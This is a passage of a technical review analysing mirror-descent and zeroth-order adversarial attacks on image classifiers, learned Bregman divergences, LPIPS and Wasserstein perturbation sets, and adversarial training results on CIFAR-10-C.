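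The term 1/n makes h strongly convex in the ℓ1 norm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for any vector v,

(Σ|vᵢ|)² ≤ Σ vᵢ²/(|δᵢ| + 1/n) × Σ(|δᵢ| + 1/n).

The last sum is ‖δ‖₁ + 1, so on an ℓ1 ball of radius R the strong convexity constant is 1/(R + 1).

Let ε now stand for the target accuracy, measured by how far a suitably scaled mirror step with the true gradient would still move. Shao and Albayrak prove that their method needs on the order of (log n)/ε⁴ queries, compared with n/ε⁴ for the Euclidean method. They assume that the feasible set lies in an ℓ1 ball of radius R, and in the version with automatic step sizes, one constant in the bound grows as R². An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ1 radius of 96, which grows in proportion to n, so log n alone does not describe how many queries the method needs there.

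Their experiments tested explanations of a classifier's decisions rather than attacks. A "pertinent positive" is a small part of an image that is enough to keep the predicted label, and a "pertinent negative" is a small addition that would change it. The search for a pertinent negative is almost an attack, since it lowers the margin between the predicted label and the highest-scoring other label. Unlike the attacks described so far, it penalizes the ℓ1 and ℓ2 size of the change instead of setting a limit, and on MNIST it can only raise pixel values.

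With 200 directions per step, the new method reached lower losses than the Euclidean one for pertinent negatives on MNIST. For pertinent positives, the Euclidean method did slightly better than the new method with fixed steps but worse than the new method with automatic steps. The new method's advantage was larger on CIFAR-10, as the theory would suggest for a higher dimension. The Euclidean method used Gaussian directions, but this can't explain much of the difference because n + 2 is so close to n.

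A longer version, *Adaptive Stochastic Optimisation of Nonconvex Composite Objectives* (Shao, Sivrikaya and Albayrak, 2022), improves the bound to about (log n)²/ε³ by reusing earlier estimates. Reusing them brought no significant gain in the experiments, and the paper leaves untargeted adversarial attacks to future work.

### Projection in an adaptive metric

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested attacks in *ZO-AdaMM*. Their method combines a two-point estimator with momentum and the kind of rescaling that AdaMI applies to exact gradients. Here v tracks the squared size of past estimates and, unlike in AdaMI, never decreases. The base function is again ½Σ√vᵢ xᵢ², so the matching projection maps a point u to the point x′ in the perturbation set that minimises the squared Mahalanobis distance Σ√vᵢ(x′ᵢ − uᵢ)².

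Chen and colleagues show that an attacker who projects in Euclidean distance instead can get stuck. Suppose the objective is 2x₁ + x₂ on the ℓ1 ball of radius 1, and the attack starts at (0.5, 0.5). Without averaging, √v is (2, 1) and the rescaled step is a sign step, say to (0.8, 0.8). Euclidean projection subtracts 0.3 from both coordinates and returns to the start, so the attack never moves. The Mahalanobis distance gives squared changes in the first coordinate twice the weight, so its projection subtracts 0.2 and 0.4 and gives (0.6, 0.4). Further steps reach the maximum at (1, 0). (The constraint printed in the paper, |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 1, must be a slip, because the objective has no maximum there.) For an ℓ∞ ball with pixel limits, both projections clip each coordinate to the same range, so the problem doesn't arise.

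In one experiment, each method searched for a single perturbation that fools an ImageNet network on 100 images at once. All methods ran for 40,000 iterations, with the same number of queries per iteration.

| Method | Images fooled | Squared ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|
| Sign steps, Euclidean projection | 74% | 67.7 |
| Raw steps, Euclidean projection | 78% | 49.9 |
| Mirror descent | 79% | 47.4 |
| ZO-AdaMM | 84% | 38.4 |

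Mirror descent with a fixed base function beat Euclidean projection by a single image. ZO-AdaMM did clearly better, although its guarantee is weaker. For constrained convex problems, its error bound after T iterations is of order n^1.5/√T, compared with √n/√T for mirror descent.

### A smoothed ℓq base function

Shi and colleagues revised their paper in September 2026, and it now contains both a detailed bound and an attack. Their base function is

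h(δ) = [Σ (δᵢ² + κ²)^(q/2)]^(2/q) / (2(q − 1)).

With κ = 0 this is a multiple of the squared ℓq norm, whose curvature can be infinite where an entry is zero. A small positive κ keeps the curvature finite. At each step the attacker queries the model along the same random directions at the new image and the previous one, and uses the difference to update a running gradient estimate. This takes four queries per direction, but the estimated difference between two nearby gradients is much less noisy than an estimate of either gradient alone.

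For p between 2 and 2 log n, they prove that the number of queries is at most of order

p n^(2/p)/ε³ + p² n/ε² + p³ n^(2−2/p).

The first term comes from the noise in the estimates. With p = 2 log n it is about (log n)/ε³, compared with n/ε³ for the Euclidean method. The other two terms come from the base function, whose gradient changes very quickly near zero when κ is small. They grow more slowly as ε shrinks, so the first term dominates only when ε is small. For an MNIST image with p = 2 log n, that means below about 0.00026, ignoring constants.

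The theorem also assumes that the ℓq radius of the feasible set does not grow with n. Both of Shi and colleagues' tests of the non-Euclidean method violate this assumption, because one uses an ℓ2 ball and the other an ℓ∞ ball.

### The synthetic test

The first test minimises ½xᵀAx + ⟨b, x⟩ over vectors x of length 1 in up to 16,384 dimensions. The vector b is a random unit vector, and the eigenvalues of A lie between −0.05 and 0.05. In the largest case, the non-Euclidean method reached an accuracy of 0.01 after 6,220 queries. A Euclidean method needed 1.58 million queries (254 times as many) with the same number of directions per step, and 754,000 (121 times as many) with 16,384 directions per step.

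The theory doesn't predict this result. At ε = 0.01 the last term of the bound is the largest. Ignoring constants, the non-Euclidean bound is tens of times higher than the Euclidean one. An upper bound can be loose, so this mismatch alone isn't a reason to doubt the experiment.

A stronger reason is that 6,220 queries do not provide enough information. Because A is so small, any x that meets the accuracy target must have a cosine above 0.99 with b or −b. Each query returns one number, so even someone who knew A exactly would learn the component of b along at most one new direction per query. After 6,220 queries, the known components would hold about 38% of b's squared length, and the best guess would have a cosine of about 0.62 with b. So no method that only queries the objective could reach the target this quickly on the problem as described. The code, the query count or the description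 probably contains an error.

### The attack on handwritten digits

The second test is an attack on 40 MNIST images with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 and a limit of 12,000 queries. The non-Euclidean method uses p = 15.

| Method | Directions per step | Images fooled | Median queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Euclidean | 69 | 38 of 40 | 1,794 |
| Euclidean | 69 | 38 of 40 | 5,382 |
| Euclidean | 784 | 2 of 40 | 7,840 |

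After 4,000 queries, the non-Euclidean attack had fooled the model on 92.5% of the images, while the Euclidean attack with 69 directions had fooled it on 25%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the non-Euclidean geometry suits the problem better, but the geometry may not be why the attack was faster.

The first estimate takes 138 queries and each later one takes 276, so the two medians correspond to 7 and 20 steps. The number of steps an attack needs depends heavily on the step size. Shi and colleagues chose step sizes for the synthetic problem by trial runs on a fixed grid, but describe no such procedure for the attack.

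The third method seems to have failed because its steps were too short. Its estimates were the most accurate of the three, with a cosine of about 0.71 at the first step, and its budget allowed four estimates. A long raw step followed by clipping is nearly a sign step, and a sign step along such an estimate should fool this model on most images. A fair comparison would tune the step size separately for each method.

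The model was also unusually easy to attack. It had 90.76% accuracy and was a linear softmax classifier, so each label's raw score is a linear function of the pixels. An attacker could change one pixel at a time, measure all 784 slopes of the attack's loss with 785 queries, and then take one sign step. For such a model the loss is convex in the image, so the step would raise it by at least the amount calculated from the slopes. This would probably fool most of the images with less than half the queries of the non-Euclidean attack. Deep networks have gradients that change from place to place, and neither result is strong evidence about them.

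### Query attacks in 2026

The comparison omitted the leading score-based attacks, several of which do not estimate gradients. Square Attack changes a random square patch of the image and keeps the change if it helps. SimBA, as *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) describes it, works through a fixed set of perpendicular directions and keeps each change that lowers the true label's probability. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh et al., 2026) describes a shift from early gradient estimators towards such search methods, which can need very few queries. The Bandits attack does estimate gradients, but it also exploits the similarity between successive gradients and between neighbouring pixels. Independent ±1 directions ignore the structure of images, whichever base function is chosen.

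An attacker can also save queries by searching a smaller space, because n in the bounds is the dimension of the search space. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) does this with an image generator by searching over the input that controls what the generator draws. In a toy problem with 8 queries per step, this search fooled the victim in 49% of runs, compared with 10% for an attack that estimated the gradient with respect to the sample itself. Dimension was not the only difference between the two attacks, because the generator kept pulling the second attack's samples back towards the original class.

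Defences have also improved, and some are especially effective against two-point estimates. The attacker divides the difference between two losses by a small ν, which magnifies any noise in the scores. The defence in *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies the model's raw scores by a random factor. If this shifts one of the two losses by 0.02 and ν is 0.001, the estimated slope is off by 20. The attacker can use a larger ν or average more queries, but both have drawbacks. Long runs of nearly identical images can also reveal an attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that decision-based attacks can need tens of thousands of very similar queries, and two-point estimation produces the same pattern.

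Attackers can't average out the effect of Javeri and colleagues' own defence by repeating queries, because it uses no randomness. It slightly alters the probabilities the model returns, keeping the same top label, so that the gradient an attacker infers from them points away from the true one. In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it substantially reduced the success rates of four leading attacks without reducing accuracy on clean images. A different mirror map would not remove the bias in the gradient estimate, because it changes only how the attacker uses that estimate.

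## Learning a divergence from images

Every base function discussed so far has a formula fixed in advance. To distinguish a brighter photograph from a noisy one in a way that depends on the image, the function has to couple neighbouring pixels, and its curvature has to change from image to image. Leghettas and Püschel get such a function, h, by training a neural network. The training makes the divergence small between a clean image and corrupted versions that should count as near, and large between the clean image and noisy versions that should count as far.

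### A network that is convex in its input

An ordinary network can't serve as h, because nothing keeps it convex and the resulting divergence could be negative. Leghettas and Püschel therefore use an input-convex network, a design that Amos, Xu and Kolter introduced in *Input Convex Neural Networks* (2016). With z₀ = x, layer l computes

zₗ = g[(Wₗx)² + Vₗzₗ₋₁ + bₗ],

where the square applies to each entry separately. The activation g is the CELU, which returns s for a positive input s and eˢ − 1 for a negative one. The weights Vₗ that act on earlier layers must be non-negative. The weights that act directly on the image can have either sign.

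The proof of convexity goes layer by layer. A linear function of x is convex, and so is its square. If the outputs of one layer are convex in x, a sum of them with non-negative weights is convex too, so the input to the next activation is a convex function f. Let m be the midpoint of x and x′. Since g never decreases,

g(f(m)) ≤ g(½f(x) + ½f(x′)) ≤ ½g(f(x)) + ½g(f(x′)),

where the second inequality holds because g is convex. A negative weight would break the argument. With a weight of −1 on x², for example, the CELU returns exp(−x²) − 1, a bell-shaped curve. (Leghettas and Püschel state that every activation must be non-decreasing. Squaring is not, but it acts directly on a linear function of x, where convexity is enough.)

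*Input Convex Neural Networks* calls the sign constraint "somewhat restrictive". The direct connections from the image partly make up for this, as *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) also notes. They let the network compare pixels. The two-pixel matrix P used earlier, which gave opposite changes a larger divergence than equal ones, corresponds to the base function ¼(x₁ + x₂)² + (9/4)(x₁ − x₂)². A single layer of squares can represent this function because the minus sign is inside the square.

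Leghettas and Püschel add (α/2)‖x‖² to the network's output, with α = 0.001. This makes h strongly convex, so D(x′‖x) is at least 0.0005‖x′ − x‖² and every Bregman ball is bounded. For ε = 1, however, this bound only keeps x′ within an ℓ2 distance of 45 from x, and two CIFAR-10 images are at most 55 apart. Any useful limit on the ball therefore has to come from the trained part of h.

### Training on one corrupted image and many noisy ones

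For each clean image x, the training data contain one corrupted version τ(x) and m noisy versions x̃¹, …, x̃ᵐ. The loss is

−log [ e^(−D(τ(x)‖x)) / (e^(−D(τ(x)‖x)) + Σᵢ e^(−D(x̃ⁱ‖x))) ].

This is the cross-entropy of a classifier that must pick the corrupted image out of the group, using the negative divergences as scores, so training needs no class labels. Leghettas and Püschel use m = 63. If all 64 images have the same divergence, the loss is log 64 ≈ 4.16. If the corrupted image's divergence is 5 lower than that of every noisy image, the loss falls to 0.35, and with a gap of 10 it is 0.003.

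The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of d‖τ(x) − x‖₂/√(n − 1) per pixel value, so the noisy images are about d times as far from x in ℓ2 distance as the corrupted image τ(x). Training draws d at random between almost 0 and 0.99, so most noisy images are closer to x than τ(x) is, some of them much closer. The loss can never reach zero on noise that is almost invisible, and it keeps increasing the curvature in noisy directions.

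Before this stage, 7,000 training steps on random images bring the mirror map close to the identity, so the divergence starts out roughly Euclidean. The main stage lasts 10 epochs and draws the corruption's severity at random from the five levels in CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Leghettas and Püschel trained a separate divergence for each of 14 corruptions. Training converged for 10 of them, including contrast, fog, brightness, zoom blur and JPEG compression. It failed for the other four, and also when they tried to cover all the corruptions with one divergence. They attribute this to the network's small size (12 convolutional and 4 fully connected layers), but they did not test a larger one.

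### Separating corruption from noise

On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Leghettas and Püschel compared the most severe contrast reduction with noise at the same ℓ2 distance. The mean divergence from the clean images was 3.8 for the contrast-reduced images and 8,385 for the noisy ones. Milder contrast reductions gave smaller divergences, although the loss function includes no comparison between severities.

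They also compared the divergence with distances between the features of the networks DINO, Unicom and MoCo v2. The table gives the average ratio of the noisy image's distance to the corrupted image's. A ratio above 1 means the noisy image is further away than the corrupted one under that measure.

| Measure | d = 0.025 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 distance | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| DINO | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
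| Unicom | 0.58 | 0.72 | 1.05 |
| MoCo v2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 1.02 |
| Learned divergence | 4.15 | 52.6 | 726.5 |

Only the learned divergence puts faint noise further away than a severe corruption. Its lead is large partly because a Bregman divergence behaves like a squared distance, and taking square roots reduces its ratios to roughly 2, 7 and 27. The comparison also favours it because Leghettas and Püschel trained it on this task, whereas the other networks learned general-purpose features.

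It isn't clear how much of the separation needs a neural network. Doubling d multiplies the divergence's ratio by 3.6 to 3.8, and a quadratic base function would multiply it by 4. Leghettas and Püschel also report that swapping the two arguments gives divergences of similar size, and exact symmetry would force h to be quadratic. The architecture also favors a quadratic h, because h is exactly quadratic wherever every CELU receives a positive input. A single trained matrix P might therefore do nearly as well, but they did not include one in the comparison.

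A divergence trained on one corruption also gives fairly small values to some other corruptions. In the next table, each row is a divergence and each column is a corruption. Each entry is the average ratio of the divergence for that column's corruption to the divergence for the corruption used in training.

| Trained on | Contrast | Fog | Zoom blur | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 1.0 | 2.32 | 4.23 | 10.97 |
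| Fog | 1.64 | 1.0 | 4.84 | 10.46 |
| Zoom blur | 1.17 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 5.34 |
| Brightness | 1.11 | 0.68 | 1.03 | 1.0 |

Under the brightness divergence, a ball about 11% larger than needed for a typical brightness change would hold typical examples of all four corruptions. Under the contrast divergence, a ball sized for typical contrast changes would exclude most brightness changes, which lie about eleven times as far from the original image as contrast changes do, but still much closer than noise.

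These tests use random noise, but an attacker searches the ball for its worst image. The loss pushes away only Gaussian noise. Unlike the threat function of Muthukumar and colleagues, it doesn't use images of other classes, so training doesn't prevent a smooth change that turns a cat into a dog from having a small divergence. The noise tests don't show whether the ball contains such images.

### Agreement with human judgement

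Leghettas and Püschel also trained a divergence on people's judgements of similarity. The data come from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018), in which people saw a small image patch with two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original. A similarity measure is scored by the share of people who agree with its choice, so guessing scores 50%. People average 73.9% because they often disagree with one another.

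The same paper introduced LPIPS, which passes two images through a convolutional network and measures the distance between the resulting internal activations. LPIPS normally starts from a network trained on ImageNet, but Leghettas and Püschel compared their divergence with a version without this pre-training.

| Category | LPIPS without pre-training | Learned divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional distortions | 51.41 | 63.65 |
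| Distortions by neural networks | 72.10 | 79.57 |
| Superresolution | 60.46 | 61.04 |
| Video deblurring | 54.25 | 56.95 |
| Colourisation | 55.18 | 61.63 |
| Frame interpolation | 55.55 | 53.73 |

The learned divergence beats the baseline in five of the six categories, but the baseline is suspiciously weak. Zhang and colleagues trained the same type of network from random weights, using only the human judgements. Their network scored 77.9% on traditional distortions, compared with 51.41% for the baseline, and beat the learned divergence in all six categories. Even plain ℓ2 distance did better than the divergence on superresolution (64.7%), colourisation (63.5%) and frame interpolation. Differences in scoring might explain part of the gap between the two papers. Unless they explain most of it, the learned divergence is a mediocre model of human judgement, and its convexity is a better reason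 to use it than its accuracy.

### What an approximate inverse map costs

Mirror descent also needs the inverse map. Leghettas and Püschel point out that the usual conditions for its existence are hard to check for a network, but here the quadratic term guarantees that the inverse exists. For any dual point z, this term makes the function h(x) − ⟨z, x⟩ strongly convex, so it has exactly one minimiser, the point where ∇h(x) = z. This point is hard to compute because the conjugate of a deep network has no usable formula.

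A second network of the same design stands in for the conjugate. Its gradient, Ψ*, should undo the mirror map, so training minimises the average of ‖Ψ*(∇h(x)) − x‖² over clean images. The second network is updated after each update of h, then trained for another 10 epochs with h frozen. However, the attack applies Ψ* at ∇h(x) + ηg, and the training doesn't include such points. Small errors in the dual space can also become large errors in the image, because strong convexity with α = 0.001 guarantees only that the exact inverse map magnifies distances by at most a factor of 1,000.

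Tan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Mirror Descent with Input-Convex Neural Networks*, analysed the effect of such errors when minimising a convex function f. They had the same arrangement of two networks, but trained them to make optimisation fast. Suppose f is strongly convex with constant μ, h is strongly convex with constant ρ, and the dual norm of f's gradient is at most G. Let e bound the inversion error at each step, measured in the dual space as the gap between where the exact and approximate steps land. With a constant step size η, their theorem implies that the average error over T steps is at most

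D(x*‖x¹)/(ηT) + ηG²/ρ + e²/(2μη²) + e²/(ρη).

The first term vanishes as T grows. With an exact inverse, e is zero, and the attacker can make the second term arbitrarily small by shrinking η. But with an approximate inverse, halving η quadruples the third term. Very short steps are therefore harmful, because the inversion error far exceeds the progress from the gradient. At η = 0, for example, the algorithm should stay at x but instead moves to Ψ*(∇h(x)).

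This happened in the X-ray image experiments of *Robust Data-Driven Accelerated Mirror Descent* (Tan, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022), when the algorithm ran past the 10 iterations used to train the maps. It became unstable with small steps and did poorly with large ones. Training had penalised inversion errors only along the first 10 iterates, so nothing kept them small after that. Adding momentum made long runs stable. *Boosting Data-Driven Mirror Descent with Randomization, Equivariance, and Acceleration* (Tan, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) proves that the accelerated method reaches the true minimum if a term that measures the inversion error stays bounded, because each mirror step has less weight as the run goes on.

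These theorems require a convex objective, so they don't cover attacks on neural networks, but the mechanism still applies. An inversion error can send the search in a poor direction and make a model look more robust than it is. It can't produce a false success, because the attacker can check both the label and the divergence of the final image. Leghettas and Püschel do not report the size of their inversion error, so it is hard to say how much it affects their attack.

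Two changes would probably reduce the error. An attacker could train the inverse on dual points that attacks reach, as Tan and colleagues do for their optimiser. They also suggest storing the dual point instead of recomputing it from the image at each step, so that the inversion error affects only where the algorithm evaluates the gradient. A line search between images discards the stored dual point, but the exact projection onto a Bregman ball would preserve it because it searches the dual segment.

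### LPIPS perturbation sets

A perturbation set can also follow human perception without a Bregman divergence. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, allow every image within an LPIPS distance of ε from the clean one:

S(x) = {x′ : ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ ε},

where F(x) lists the network's normalised activations. In a study of several kinds of attack, this distance had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed the change. Nobody appears to have run a similar test on learned Bregman balls.

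The set need not be convex. Suppose the only feature is the product x₁x₂, the clean image is (0.5, 0.5) and ε is 0.05. The images (0.25, 1) and (1, 0.25) have the same feature value as the clean image, 0.25, so both are permitted. Their average, (0.625, 0.625), has a feature value of about 0.39, so it isn't permitted. No Bregman ball has this shape, and the guarantees for Bregman projection don't apply.

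Perceptual PGD, one of two attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues built, linearises both the loss and the features. With J as the matrix of derivatives of F, the best short step points along (JᵀJ)⁻¹g, which is a preconditioned gradient step with P = JᵀJ. Since J changes with the image, the attack has to solve a new linear system at every step, which it does approximately using five iterations of the conjugate gradient method. Mirror descent with a learned h also adapts its preconditioning to the image, but it evaluates the inverse map once instead of solving a linear system.

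For the projection, they describe two approximations. Newton's method moves the image down the gradient of the LPIPS distance by the amount that would reach the boundary if the distance were linear, and usually takes two or three rounds. Bisection searches the straight segment back to x, a heuristic that Leghettas and Püschel also use. It is safer on a Bregman ball than on an LPIPS ball. The divergence is convex in x′ and has its minimum at x, so it can only rise along a segment leading away from x, which therefore crosses the boundary once. The LPIPS distance can rise above ε, fall below it and rise again, so bisection may stop at a crossing close to x when a better one lies further out.

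The other attack projects only once, at the end. Until then, it maximises the loss minus a penalty, λ max(0, ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂ − ε), and multiplies λ by 10 after any round that ends outside the set. On the most robust CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 26.6% under Perceptual PGD and 9.8% under the penalty attack, with the same set and radius. Perceptual PGD therefore overstated the model's robustness by at least 16.8 percentage points. Approximate projection may not be the only reason, because the two attacks also take different steps.

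### Wasserstein perturbation sets

The Wasserstein distance treats brightness as mass and measures the least total movement, mass times distance, needed to turn one image into the other. Moving 0.1 of brightness to the next pixel gives a distance of 0.1, and moving it two pixels gives 0.2, although both changes have the same size in every ℓp norm. Small shifts of an object therefore produce small Wasserstein distances. A transport plan Π records how much mass goes from each pixel i to each pixel j, and the Wasserstein distance is the minimum of Σ CᵢⱼΠᵢⱼ over all such plans, where Cᵢⱼ is the distance between the pixels.

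Linear constraints on the plan Π define the set of permitted images, so the set is convex with flat faces, which a Bregman ball can't have because its divergence is strictly convex. Projecting onto this set also takes a lot of computation, because Π has an entry for every pair of pixels. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter made such attacks practical in 2019 with a method they called projected Sinkhorn iterations.

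The ordinary Sinkhorn algorithm finds a transport plan with low cost between two known images. It adds λ Σ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ to the cost, which turns the problem into a KL projection of the matrix with entries exp(−Cᵢⱼ/λ) onto the set of valid plans. The algorithm starts from that matrix and repeats two steps.

1. Rescale each row of Π so that it sums to the brightness of that pixel in the first image.
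2. Rescale each column so that it sums to the brightness of that pixel in the second image.

Each rescaling is an exact KL projection onto one of the two sets of constraints, by the same calculation that gives the rescaling in Hedge. Alternating between the two projections finds a plan that satisfies both sets. Bregman introduced his divergences for this kind of problem.

The entropy term makes the plan spread mass more than necessary. To turn the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.4) into (0.5, 0.5), the optimal transport plan moves 0.1 from the first pixel to the second. With λ = 0.5, the Sinkhorn plan moves 0.126 one way and 0.026 back, for a transport cost of 0.152. An attacker with a budget of 0.12 would wrongly reject this image, whose true cost is only 0.1. A smaller λ reduces the error but usually requires more iterations.

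In an attack, the second image is unknown. The attacker has a point u outside the set and wants the permitted image x′ nearest to it, so the algorithm minimises ½‖x′ − u‖² plus the entropy term, subject to the transport budget. The row step stays the same. The column step now has to find the new brightness as well, by solving

x′ⱼ = Sⱼ exp((uⱼ − x′ⱼ)/λ)

for each pixel, where Sⱼ is the column's sum before rescaling by the exponential factor. A third step adjusts a multiplier on the transport cost until the plan meets the budget.

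The KL divergence here applies to transport plans and is used only to compute the projection. The distance from x′ to u is still Euclidean, and the transport cost alone determines which images the attacker may use. A plan moves brightness but doesn't create any, so the set excludes a uniformly brightened photograph, whatever the radius.

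## Adversarial training on a learned Bregman ball

Leghettas and Püschel built their divergence to train image classifiers adversarially, with Bregman balls as the perturbation sets. Training on a ball that contains low-contrast or blurred versions of an image but not noisy ones should teach the classifier to handle blur and low contrast. Images corrupted in these ways lie far outside any ℓ2 ball on which training works. The resulting models handle low contrast much better than earlier adversarially trained models. Their advantage over a model trained without any attack is smaller, and on some corruptions they have almost none.

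### The attack line by line

During training, the attack takes a single step from the clean image x. Let h be the learned base function, Ψ* the second network's approximation to the inverse map, and g the gradient of the classifier's loss at x.

1. Set the step size to η = ε/10,000, where ε is the radius of the Bregman ball.
2. Apply the mirror map: z = ∇h(x).
3. Take the gradient step in the dual space: w = z + ηg.
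4. Apply the learned inverse: x* = Ψ*(w).
5. If D(x*‖x) exceeds ε, move x* back towards x along the straight segment between them until the divergence is at most ε.
6. Clip every pixel to [0,1].

The first three steps are exact mirror descent. The fourth uses an approximation of the inverse map, and the fifth searches between images instead of using the Bregman projection, which would follow the segment in the dual space.

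Leghettas and Püschel call the fifth step a binary search, but it stops at the first point inside the ball and never moves back out towards the boundary. If each round halves the distance to x and the divergence is roughly quadratic, the divergence at the final point can be as little as a quarter of the budget.

Their printed pseudocode also seems to have two lines in the wrong order. After each failed round, it increases the fraction of the displacement it keeps, from 1/2 to 3/4 to 7/8, and applies this fraction to the already shortened displacement. The total fraction kept is then 0.5, 0.375, 0.328 and so on, never dropping below 0.289. For a quadratic divergence, the loop would run forever whenever x* had a divergence above about 12ε. The training runs did finish, so either the real code is different or x* never had a divergence that large.

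Clipping comes last, and it can take the image out of the ball because the learned h couples pixels. Even a small change in pixel values may increase the divergence a lot. At an ℓ2 distance of around 10 from the clean image, severe contrast reductions had a mean divergence of 3.8, while noise had a mean divergence of 8,385. Clipping four pixel values by 0.1 each changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.2. If divergence scales roughly with the square of the distance, noise of that size would have a divergence of about 3 to 5, similar to that of a severe contrast reduction. The real effect of clipping could be smaller, because the corrupted images used to train h also contain saturated pixels, and h may therefore assign them a lower divergence.

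### How far a single step goes

The step size in the first line comes from a schedule for T-step attacks, which sets η = ε·10^(−4t/T) at step t. With ten steps, η would fall from about 0.4ε to ε/10,000. With one step, η is just ε/10,000.

An exact mirror step of this size would hardly use the ball. Because h is strongly convex with α = 0.001, the divergence of an exact step from x is at most

η²‖g‖²/(2α) = 0.000005 · ε²‖g‖².

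Leghettas and Püschel do not report their radius, but ε = 4 would be enough for a typical severe contrast reduction. With that radius and a gradient of ℓ2 norm 10, the step uses at most 0.2% of the budget. The step could leave the ball and start the search only if the norm exceeded 220.

If the code follows the printed formula, any larger change to the image must come from the error of the learned inverse. Even with η = 0, the attack returns Ψ*(∇h(x)) instead of x. Training on these imperfect reconstructions would be closer to data augmentation than to adversarial training, because the changes would not be chosen to raise the loss. A control run with η = 0 would show how much the gradient contributes, but the paper does not include one.

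### The cost of training

Leghettas and Püschel report that, on a single V100 graphics processor, their method takes about twice as long as standard adversarial training. Each evaluation of the divergence takes two forward passes and one backward pass through the convex network, and each mirror or inverse map takes another backward pass.

Standard adversarial training is already slower than ordinary training. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, measured 0.8 hours for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 hours for one-step ℓp adversarial training. At those speeds, the mirror-descent version would take about 2.6 hours, about three times as long as ordinary training.

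The factor of two seems to leave out the training of the divergence. During that training, h processes about 32 million images, or 65 for each of the 50,000 training images in each of 10 epochs. The classifier processes 7.5 million in its 150 epochs. The inverse network then needs further training. A defender does this training only once per divergence and can reuse the result for any number of classifiers.

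### RLAT, the main baseline

Leghettas and Püschel compare their models with two others trained on attacks, one using ℓ2 PGD with radius 0.1 and the other using relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT). Kireev and colleagues introduced RLAT to avoid the difficult projection onto an LPIPS ball.

LPIPS limits how far an attack may change the activations inside a network. The hard part is to find an image that produces the desired activations, and RLAT skips it. Suppose one layer computes features φ(x) and the rest of the classifier, q, turns them into a prediction. RLAT solves

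max over v of l(q(φ(x) + v), y) subject to ‖v‖₂ ≤ ε,

where v changes the features directly. Some of the altered features may correspond to no image at all. The relaxed problem still includes every feature vector that the LPIPS limit allows, so its worst loss is at least as high. Projection only requires rescaling v. The full method perturbs several layers at once with a single gradient step, and training took 1.8 hours. The perceptual adversarial training of Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, which attacks the image itself, took 9.4 hours.

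### Results on CIFAR-10-C

All the models in the table are PreAct ResNet-18 networks. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly, averaged over the five severities of each corruption. The last four rows show mirror-descent models, each labelled by the corruption used to train its divergence.

| Training | Contrast | Fog | Zoom blur | Brightness | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
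| Ordinary | 78.13 | 88.72 | 78.86 | 93.46 | 95.12 |
| ℓ2 PGD | 63.92 | 77.47 | 85.87 | 91.88 | 93.52 |
| RLAT | 62.87 | 77.00 | 85.88 | 91.72 | 93.27 |
| Contrast divergence | 87.40 | 90.34 | 80.81 | 92.51 | 94.04 |
| Fog divergence | 83.77 | 90.87 | 81.84 | 93.03 | 94.62 |
| Zoom-blur divergence | 90.03 | 90.50 | 79.59 | 93.47 | 95.16 |
| Brightness divergence | 88.61 | 90.16 | 79.16 | 93.31 | 94.71 |

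The paper's abstract reports a gain of 27.16 points on contrast, which is the difference between the zoom-blur model (90.03%) and RLAT (62.87%). Ordinary training reaches 78.13%, so the zoom-blur model improves on it by 11.90 points. The other 15.26 points, more than half of the reported gain, come from RLAT scoring below ordinary training.

Most of the remaining gain is at the highest severity, where the zoom-blur model scores 78.05% and ordinary training 38.68%. At the lowest severity the scores are 95.00% and 94.52%. (The five scores printed for ordinary training average 79.68%, not 78.13%, so at least one number is wrong. If the average is the mistake, the overall gain shrinks to 10.35 points.)

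On fog, the best mirror-descent model scores 13.87 points above RLAT but only 2.15 above ordinary training. On brightness, the best one beats ordinary training by 0.01 points, or about five of 50,000 test images, and the other three are slightly worse than ordinary training.

Zoom blur is the weak point of mirror-descent training, whose best model gains 3 points over ordinary training, while PGD and RLAT both gain about 7. The model trained with the zoom-blur divergence scores 79.59% there, only 0.73 points above ordinary training and 6.29 below RLAT, although it is the best model on contrast.

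The two baselines seem fair. Kireev and colleagues' figures for RLAT on these four corruptions are within half a point of those in the table. They also found that accuracy on contrast falls as the ℓ2 radius grows, from 76.4% with ordinary training to 72.3% at radius 0.01, 63.5% at 0.1 and 44.0% at 1. Accuracy on fog follows the same pattern, probably because both corruptions shrink the brightness differences between pixels, and ℓ2 training teaches a model to ignore small differences. But on Gaussian noise, training at radius 0.1 raised accuracy from 47.1% to 83.4%.

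### Why the training corruption is not the best-defended one

The zoom-blur and brightness models also score well on contrast. Leghettas and Püschel attribute this to the models' divergences, which generalise so that a ball sized for zoom blur or for brightness changes also contains many contrast-reduced images.

That explains why training on one corruption can help with others, but each model should still be the best of the four on the corruption it was trained on, and only the fog model is. The brightness model does better on contrast than the contrast model, and the zoom-blur model ranks third on zoom blur.

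One possible reason is that a one-step attack visits only a small part of the ball. The ball may contain blurred images, but the attack moves towards a higher loss and may not produce anything like a blur. Another possible reason is that the step is so small that errors in the learned inverse may cause most of the change. The classifier would then train on distortion introduced by the two networks, which may have little to do with the corruption that shaped the ball.

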